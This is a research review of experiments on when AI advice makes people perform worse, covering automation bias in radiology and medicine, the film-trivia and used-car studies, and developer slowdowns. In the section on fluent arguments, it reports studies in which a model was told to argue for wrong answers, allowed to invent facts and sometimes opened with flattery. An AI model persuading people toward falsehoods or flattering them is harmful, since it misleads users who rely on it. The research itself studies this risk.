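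### Tasks chosen because the model fails

Boston Consulting Group's staff helped design the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and the researchers revised it over several rounds of testing. Mollick wrote that designing such a case was not easy because GPT-4 was good at so much of the work. In Big Think's *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, he describes the final version as combining a tricky statistical issue with misleading data.

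A task chosen in this way can show that harm is possible, and it is an efficient way to study how people respond to wrong advice, but it can't show how often harm happens. The researchers also picked the 18 shoe tasks because GPT-4 could do them, so the ratio of 18 tasks to one comes from the design and doesn't show what share of a consultant's work GPT-4 can do. The preregistration, the plan the researchers filed before the experiment, did not describe the specific tasks in detail or mention a jagged frontier.

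Choosing hard questions can also distort how gullible people seem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants agreed with a model's wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time. The researchers had deliberately used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. On such questions the wrong answer often sounds true, and the researchers warn that their choice of questions probably caused the pattern. The same caution applies to experiments that use questions about film details chosen so that the model would get them wrong.

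How much a rare failure matters depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does. Suppose an AI raises the success rate by 15 points on tasks it can do and lowers it by 19 points, as in the business case, on tasks it can't. The user's average success rate falls only if more than 44% of the tasks are beyond the model. If a spoiled task does five times as much harm as an improved task does good, the AI does net harm once more than about 14% of the tasks are beyond it. The 15 points and the factor of five are invented, and the calculation for a real job would require knowing its mix of tasks.

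The medical trial is less open to this objection. Doctors wrote its scenarios, which ranged from trivial to deadly, and the chatbots on their own identified the conditions in nearly all of them, so the questions were not chosen to defeat the model. The trial's weakness is that its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in pain may mention more symptoms or describe them less clearly.

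### The ordinary mix of work

The broadest evidence on ordinary tasks comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from a US Department of Labor database of occupations, wrote up to two examples of each, and had several models from a pool of 41 language models attempt each example. Workers with experience of the job rated the results on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

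Across all models and tasks, 60% of the outputs reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Acceptance ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial text component. The models often succeeded and often failed in every job family, so a user who knows that a model is "good at legal work" still knows little about whether it can do a particular legal task.

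The length of a task is also a poor guide to whether the model will fail. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the acceptance rate falls by only about 6.6 percentage points, and Mertens and colleagues found no clear relationship in roughly half of the job families. For most of these tasks, trusting the model with short jobs and checking the long ones would not catch many of the failures.

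These figures probably overstate how well the models do across all work, because Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the tasks and kept only those where it estimated a time saving of at least 10%. On the other hand, the 40% that fell short includes drafts that a worker could use after some editing, and the average includes small and old models.

The study also tested models without users, so it can't show how many of the unacceptable drafts would have caused negative uplift. The raters knew the work and were looking for faults, while a user who was hurried or new to the job might accept some drafts they rejected. To find out how often AI makes people worse at ordinary work, researchers would have to sample tasks before checking how well the model does them, then randomly assign AI access. A trial of experienced software developers came close to this by using their own projects.

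### How results age

Dell'Acqua and colleagues released their first working paper in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, both with the same GPT-4 results. They acknowledge that a new model may be able to do a task that was beyond earlier ones. No rerun of the business case with a later model seems to have been published, so it is unknown whether consultants using one would still do worse than those working without AI. The 60% and 71% figures come from a 2023 model on a task designed around its weaknesses.

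The medical trial is also becoming dated. OpenAI told CNA that the model behind the results is no longer in service and that current ones answer health questions much better. That claim rests on the company's internal data and concerns the models' answers, whereas the larger loss in the trial came from the conversations between participants and the model. Bean and colleagues plan to repeat the study in other countries and languages and over time, which would test whether better models close the gap.

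Later work shows that models have improved but remain uneven. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was similar for short and long tasks. If it continues, the best models will produce acceptable work on 88% to 97% of the tasks in their study by 2030, though they describe this as a fast scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes capabilities as "jagged", with systems that do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

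Evidence about where models are weak goes out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review published in July 2026, gives ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, as a durable example of human advantage. People solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, while leading systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. But the review's latest scores are from the end of 2025, so they don't cover any model released in 2026.

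A better model does not necessarily reduce the harm from its remaining errors. Mollick describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applicants' mathematical ability from their applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one, because they spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations blindly. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

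Suppose a weaker model is wrong on 40 of 100 tasks, and a wary user accepts 20% of its errors. She ends up with eight wrong answers from the model. If a stronger model is wrong on only 15 tasks but she accepts 80% of its errors, she ends up with twelve. She may still do better overall, because the stronger model also corrects more of her own mistakes. But a model's accuracy and the share of its errors that people accept can rise together, so a measurement of that share for one model may not hold for the next.

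## Why people accept wrong answers

The harm from a model's errors depends on *s*, the rate at which people accept wrong advice, which varies widely. The dermatologists in the lesion study gave up right answers after wrong advice 14% of the time. In 2026 experiments on film trivia, people who could consult an AI gave up at least two-thirds of the answers they would have got right alone.

A user has several chances to avoid accepting a wrong answer. She can find it unconvincing, admit that she doesn't know, check another source, or trust the model less after it has misled her. All of these safeguards can fail, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

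### The pull of a fluent argument

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model could talk people into an answer. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again. The adviser was a model (GPT-4.5 in three of the four experiments). The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

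In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of students switched to it. Other students saw only a one-line message that gave the wrong answer without reasons, and 17% switched. Much of the effect therefore came from the argument, even though conversations in these experiments were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment.

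Wrong arguments persuaded unsure people about as well as right ones did. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage of about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know are usually closer to 50% confident.

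These rates probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary error is, because a chatbot that makes a mistake hasn't been told to defend it. The model was also more persuasive when it opened with flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

### When "I don't know" disappears

A user who can't judge an argument can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes that decision. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. The model was wrong almost every time.

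In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. About a tenth of requests to the model had failed, so the researchers ran a replication that showed participants wrong answers recorded earlier. In the replication, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The three later experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% right and those with AI got 9.2%, an uplift ratio of 0.33. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the model's errors must have replaced answers they would otherwise have got right.

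Some groups in these experiments earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". The table shows the results of the fourth of the five experiments, where participants saw a reminder of the payment before every question. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and "I don't know" responses.

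| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, money | 16% | 8% | 76% |

People with AI were a little more careful when playing for money. They consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got slightly more right. But at these rates, a person playing for money would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI, 36 cents with it, and nothing by declining every question. The stakes were small, but large compared with the £0.30 participants received for taking part.

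The effect occurred even when people did not ask for advice. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. Unpaid participants who saw it declined 1% of questions and got 7% right, while those without AI declined 35% and got 27% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Unpaid participants lost nothing by passing on a guess, and paid ones should have answered whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average, so their mistake was being that confident, not choosing to answer.

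The accuracy figures apply only to questions the model fails. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Confidence without checking

Without AI, participants in the film experiments had a fairly accurate sense of what they knew. Those not playing for money reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the answers right. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and their accuracy was 10%. Money raised accuracy with AI to 17%, but average confidence was still 74.

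People can also become overconfident when AI helps them. WBUR (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Those with AI scored three points higher than those without it, but overestimated their scores by four points. This doesn't always happen. The novices who took the biology test were more confident with a model, but their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better.

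Misplaced confidence matters because a person who feels sure has little reason to check. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that chatbots also remove a prompt to check, because a web search may turn up conflicting sources while a chatbot gives one decisive answer. They did not record whether participants looked anything up, so they can't tell whether people with AI checked less. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters gives stronger evidence of this, because those with the better AI spent less time on each application.

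### Agreement taken as proof

Users may also think they have checked an answer when they have only seen the same evidence again. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

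People make a related mistake when they combine an AI's opinion with their own. Suppose a user's reading makes her 80% sure of an answer, and an AI that has read the same sources also reports 80%. The AI has added no new evidence, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats its opinion as independent, she multiplies her odds of 4 to 1 by the AI's 4 to 1, gets 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. A chatbot that only elaborates on the user's own idea creates the same false impression of support.

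Economists call this habit correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of it for people who work with AI. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a mostly MIT team that includes the same researchers, applied a version of the model to data. The user and the AI each hold a number of equally informative clues to a yes-or-no question, and four quantities matter:

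- τ_H, the strength of the user's evidence, which is proportional to her number of clues
- τ_A, the strength of the AI's evidence
- λ, the share of the AI's clues that the user already has
- β, the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight

If she ignores the overlap completely, then:

accuracy = Φ[(τ_H + β·τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²·τ_A + 2β·λ·τ_A))]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio of signal to noise into a probability. Her accuracy alone is Φ[√(τ_H/2)]. Comparing the two expressions for a user who gives the AI full weight shows that she does worse with it when:

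τ_A/τ_H < 2λ − 1

So the AI can only harm her if it has less evidence than she does and she already knows more than half of it.

Suppose someone has ten clues, is right 80% of the time alone, and treats an AI's advice as new evidence. An AI that has one of the same ten clues lowers her accuracy to 79.2%, and an AI that has three of them lowers it to 78.6%. The more capable AI does more harm because she counts more of her evidence twice. If the AI has all ten, her accuracy returns to 80%, because counting everything twice doesn't change which answer the evidence favours.

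These losses are small. By the same equation, a user who gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. She can lose more if she also trusts the AI too much. If she gave three times the proper weight to an AI that has two of her ten clues, her accuracy would fall to 75%. Correlation neglect therefore explains overconfidence better than it explains large losses of accuracy.

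The data that Kong and colleagues used also contain little direct evidence of it. The data come from ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The AI and its users shared so few clues that the researchers could barely estimate whether people noticed the overlap. They could estimate trust precisely, and found that people gave the AI only 0.285 of the proper weight. At that weight, the AI could make users do worse only if those users already had more than about 86% of its clues.

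### Errors that leave trust intact

A bad model could not mislead users for long if they noticed its errors and trusted it less afterwards. Jones and colleagues tested whether people do this by giving them an adviser that was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. Some participants were told the correct answer after every conversation, and others never were. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

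| Fifth conversation | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| | No | 90% | 89% |
| Question the person had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| | No | 38% | 48% |
| The same, with a one-line message instead of a conversation | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| | No | 19% | 16% |

People who never learned the correct answers trusted the consistently wrong adviser about as much as the consistently right one, and the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. Participants who learned the correct answers became more wary, but when they were unsure, 61% still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. On questionnaires they rated it as often wrong, so some of them evidently followed it despite knowing it was unreliable.

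Persuasion was statistically indistinguishable from chance only when people had feedback, had started out sure of a right answer, and were dealing with the consistently wrong adviser. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 3% of such people would switch by chance, while 21% switched after a conversation and 6% after a one-line message. The adviser probably still had some influence, since 21% is seven times the chance rate and the group had only about fifty people.

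Feedback can also make people more likely to accept a good adviser's rare mistakes. When feedback had shown people that the adviser was right four times, 67% gave up a right answer that they were sure of, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback.

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant with the same instructions to persuade. Nobody told them which, though 94% of those talking to the model guessed it was an AI. Over all conversations, including those that began in agreement, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%. When the adviser argued for a false answer in the last conversation, the model succeeded 63% of the time and the human 33%.

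The human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust a model more than an expert. The model's messages were four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. When it had to argue for a true answer, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers, so some of the extra trust was reasonable. Still, the result differs from the usual finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, according to the research that Marcoccia and colleagues review. Capraro told IBM that the film participants seemed to be outsourcing their judgment instead of weighing a second opinion.

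People do respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

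A participant who expected the tool to do as well for her as in the demonstration should have bid about 45 cents after the best demonstration, 35 after the middle one and 25 after the worst. People did lower their trust, but their bids fell by only six cents between the best and the worst demonstration, less than a third of the 20-cent drop that the errors justified. They also undervalued the tool when it was good, which is a different problem from accepting wrong answers.

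### Rejecting right advice

In the used-car experiment, participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Rejections of right advice were still more than twice as common, at 20.8% of all decisions compared with 9.7% for wrong advice, because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong.

That ability was too weak to help them. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but the four groups were right between 62% and 67% of the time. Mishra and colleagues had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether people did better or worse with the advice than they would have alone.

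People in the ChatBench data were also too cautious, giving AI help about a quarter of the proper weight, but it still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Kong and colleagues calculate that proper trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama model. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. In the lesion study, too, the dermatologists' main failing was ignoring correct advice.

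Some people accept wrong advice more readily than others, probably partly because they have less information to weigh against it. Someone judging a car had photographs, specifications and some experience of buying cars, while someone answering a film question had only her memory. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their own answers were harder to persuade. This protects them when they are right, but it also leads them to reject corrections when they are wrong.

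### Help that does less harm

Some ways of presenting AI help make people better at resisting the AI's errors, and others only make them follow it more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared ten forms of help at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, using an AI fact-checker that showed them various combinations of its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two other forms on 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model, had low confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model split the question into parts, left the parts on which it had low confidence to the person, and combined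 the results.

| Change in the help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial assessments added (Mishra and colleagues) | Accepted 74.7% of advice, up from 69.8% | Rejected 35.8% of advice, down from 41.9% | +2.2 points, possibly chance |
| Explanations added (Mishra and colleagues) | Accepted 74.6%, up from 69.9% | Rejected 37.7%, down from 40.0%, possibly chance | +2.9 points |
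| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Helped | Did not hurt | See below |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, possibly chance | 38.3%, up from 28.4% |
| Question split into parts (Xu and colleagues) | Not separated | Not separated | +10 to +25 points on three sets of questions, 0 on three others |

People have done best when shown the evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and passed the other 280, out of 1,918, to people. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. The published totals imply that people given search results and quotations but no verdict were right on roughly 85% of them. With their help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the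 AI alone. Help that included a verdict, an explanation or a confidence score led people to rely on the AI too much.

This fits the formula for *r* and *s*. On those 280 sentences, the people were more accurate than the AI, so anyone who accepted its right and wrong verdicts equally often would have done worse than they would have alone. A person who is shown a quotation can judge it herself, instead of only accepting or rejecting a verdict.

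Showing people only the evidence has drawbacks too. The user has to read it, and she doesn't get the AI's verdict even on questions where the AI is nearly always right. Jain and colleagues found that the form of help that worked best across all the sentences was not the one that worked best on the difficult ones. As people got better at the task with practice, evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer began to make them do worse, which is negative uplift.

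Seeing two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by about ten points, but only to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7% on its own. Most of the gain came from accepting right suggestions. The experiment had no group that saw a single answer, so it can't show whether a second answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one.

Splitting a question into parts helped with looking up facts, reading long texts and answering difficult academic questions. It didn't help with detecting deception, probably because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was lying. Each gain is based on few questions, since the 191 questions were spread over eight sources. The method also requires the model to divide the question sensibly, and a user who accepts a bad division may never see the part that matters.

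The used-car experiment suggests that more information doesn't always help. The partial assessments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and accuracy rose only because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy.

Asking users for their own answer first is a simple remedy. Jain and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which it reduced overreliance, and Mishra and colleagues note that such methods take more effort from the user. But it isn't enough by itself. Every participant in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered and rated their confidence before seeing any advice, yet without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser still swayed 48% of those who had started out correct and confident. The hotel-review and art participants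 also answered first and still lost accuracy to wrong advice. People who commit to an answer may also defend it when it is wrong, so they could lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

Kong and colleagues suggest deciding whether to show people the AI's answers for each combination of users, AI and type of question, based on how capable the AI is and how far its evidence overlaps with the users' own. A designer would withhold the answers where the AI is weak, show them where the AI and the users each know something the other doesn't, and let the AI decide alone where it is much stronger. Choosing between people and the AI question by question, as Jain and colleagues did, also requires a reliable sign of how likely the AI is to be right. Researchers at Google DeepMind had one for their fact-checker, because they sampled its verdict 50 times and measured how often the samples agreed. Xu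 and colleagues got a less clear signal from GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was similar on right and wrong answers. Choosing between the model and people based on that confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Even perfect choices would have added only 8.9 points, the share of questions that people got right and the model got wrong.

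## Which users lose most

The group that accepts wrong advice most often (the highest *s* in the formula) may not be the group whose performance falls furthest. Novices seem likely to be misled most often by confident errors, because they know least about whether an answer is right. In the three-user example, the novice did accept the most wrong advice, but she lost only a third as many marks to it as the intermediate user because she had fewer right answers to lose.

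### Radiologists at three levels of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

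| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average mammography experience | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Accuracy when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Gap | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |
| Bias towards suggestions that were too high | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
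| Accuracy over all 40 images (calculated) | 62% | 64% | 71% |

The less experience the radiologists had, the more strongly they followed suggestions that were too high. The gap in accuracy puts the groups in the same order, but the inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists were almost equally inaccurate when the suggestion was wrong, even though the inexperienced group had a far higher bias score. Some moderately experienced radiologists may have moved only part of the way towards a wrong rating, which lowers the bias score but still produces a wrong answer.

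Trust probably explains part of the difference. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves two out of ten for skill. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and Dratsch said this surprised him in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

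The experiment does not measure negative uplift, because nobody rated the mammograms without the AI. The 60-point gap combines what the inexperienced radiologists gained from right suggestions with what they lost from wrong ones. Right suggestions brought them level with colleagues who had a decade of practice, which they would probably not have managed alone. Over all 40 images, they did worse with the AI only if they could have rated more than about 62% correctly alone. For the very experienced radiologists, the threshold is about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists, who followed the most wrong suggestions, could therefore have gained overall while the very experienced, who followed the fewest, lost. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated.

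In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as normal without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

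All three groups did about equally well alone, so their losses differ almost entirely because of how often they followed the AI. The inexperienced readers gave up at least 12 of the 19 ratings they had got right, the moderately experienced 4 of 18, and the very experienced apparently none. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition, and these figures cover only false alarms, but on such scans the claim about novices holds for both quantities.

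*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar split among trainee radiologists. Misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging held steady. The early-stage trainees had little room to do worse at choosing the correct BI-RADS category, which they did for only 44% of malignant cases even with correct advice, though they made the right decision about what to do next in 92%.

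The least experienced people in all three studies were still doctors or trainees in radiology. They could do much of the task alone, so they resemble the hypothetical intermediate user more than the novice.

### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

The radiology experiments tested narrow tools that suggest a rating or mark a spot on a scan. A language model can also give reasons, and doctors can decide whether to ask it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three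 of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three other cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average loss across all cases, or 28 points on the reasoning score. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the bad advice could have been larger.

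The trial compared flawed AI with error-free AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. All of them took the course, so it also can't show whether the course made them more careful.

Planted errors are also weak evidence about ordinary clinics, where the advice is usually better and doctors have the patient in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether physicians in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. Software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers took as strong evidence against direct copying. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show what those doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

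### Weaker and stronger businesses in Kenya

Much advice is only right for some people. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The control group received business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over two months about their revenues and profits.

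On average, the assistant made no clear difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that were doing better or worse than the median before the trial, and these two groups moved in opposite directions:

| | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.38) |
| p-value | 0.007 | 0.07 |
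| Approximate change in revenue or profit | −8% | +15% |

The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse and that stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15%. The loss is better established than the gain because the stronger businesses' results varied more.

Weaker and stronger owners differed in which suggestions they followed, not in the quality of their questions or the answers they got. Both groups sent a similar number of messages on similar topics, and software trained on those messages could not predict which group an owner belonged to. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and both groups changed their businesses in response. In the control group, 39% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and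 the assistant raised this share by 11.8 percentage points. Stronger owners made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a popular car-wash detergent.

Cutting prices is sound advice for some shops, but revenue falls if lower prices don't bring in enough customers. So a model can harm users without making a false statement. In the formula's terms, the two groups probably differed more in how well they chose advice than in how much they accepted.

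The explanation is less certain than the effect. Otis and colleagues explored the messages only after seeing the results, and they couldn't test whether the discounts caused the losses. Owners also reported their own revenues. Some businesses may have been weak because of their location or a lack of money rather than the owner's lack of skill. The median participant had a college degree and had run the business for only a year. David Holtz, one of the researchers, still reads the result as evidence that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and he told Columbia Business School that human coaches might help those who lack it.

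### Experienced developers who worked more slowly

Experts should be safest from wrong advice, since they are most likely to recognise it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that tested whether AI helps experts. The 16 participants were software developers who had worked for an average of five years on the projects in the trial, which were large and old and had strict quality standards. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

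Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval 2% to 39%), so they completed about 16% fewer tasks per hour, which is negative uplift in speed. Developers were free to work without AI on any task, and could have avoided the loss if they had known when AI would slow them down.

The developers did not realize that AI had slowed them down. They expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but developers thought it had taken 80. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

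The finished code was similar in quality with and without AI, and other developers usually reviewed it before it went into the project. The developers using AI lost time but did not let many more errors through.

### The cost of checking

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

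A simple model shows how careful checking can make people slower. Suppose a task takes T minutes alone. With AI, the user first spends c minutes on prompting, waiting and checking. With probability p, the draft is good enough to keep after f minutes of cleaning up, and otherwise she does the whole task herself. Then:

time with AI = c + p·f + (1 − p)·T

A user saves time with AI only if p > c/(T − f), where p is the chance that the AI's draft is usable, c is the time she spends prompting and checking, f is the time she spends cleaning up a usable draft, and T is the time the task takes her without AI. The table uses invented figures of 20 minutes for c, 15 minutes for f, and 40% for p.

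| User | Time alone | Time with AI | Change | Usable drafts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30 min | 44 min | +47% | Impossible |
| Intermediate | 60 min | 62 min | +3% | 44% |
| Beginner | 180 min | 134 min | −26% | 12% |

The expert loses time even if every draft is usable, because checking and cleaning up take longer than doing the work. This fits the trial, in which developers slowed down more on tasks they knew better. The accuracy formula leaves out this lost time because it counts only right and wrong answers, so it shows no loss when an expert rejects bad advice.

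The model makes beginners look better off than they are, because it assumes that everyone finds every error in the same 20 minutes. A beginner may need much longer, or may not be able to check at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify independently. People can also check less without meaning to. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated that there was none, and eye-tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at those images.

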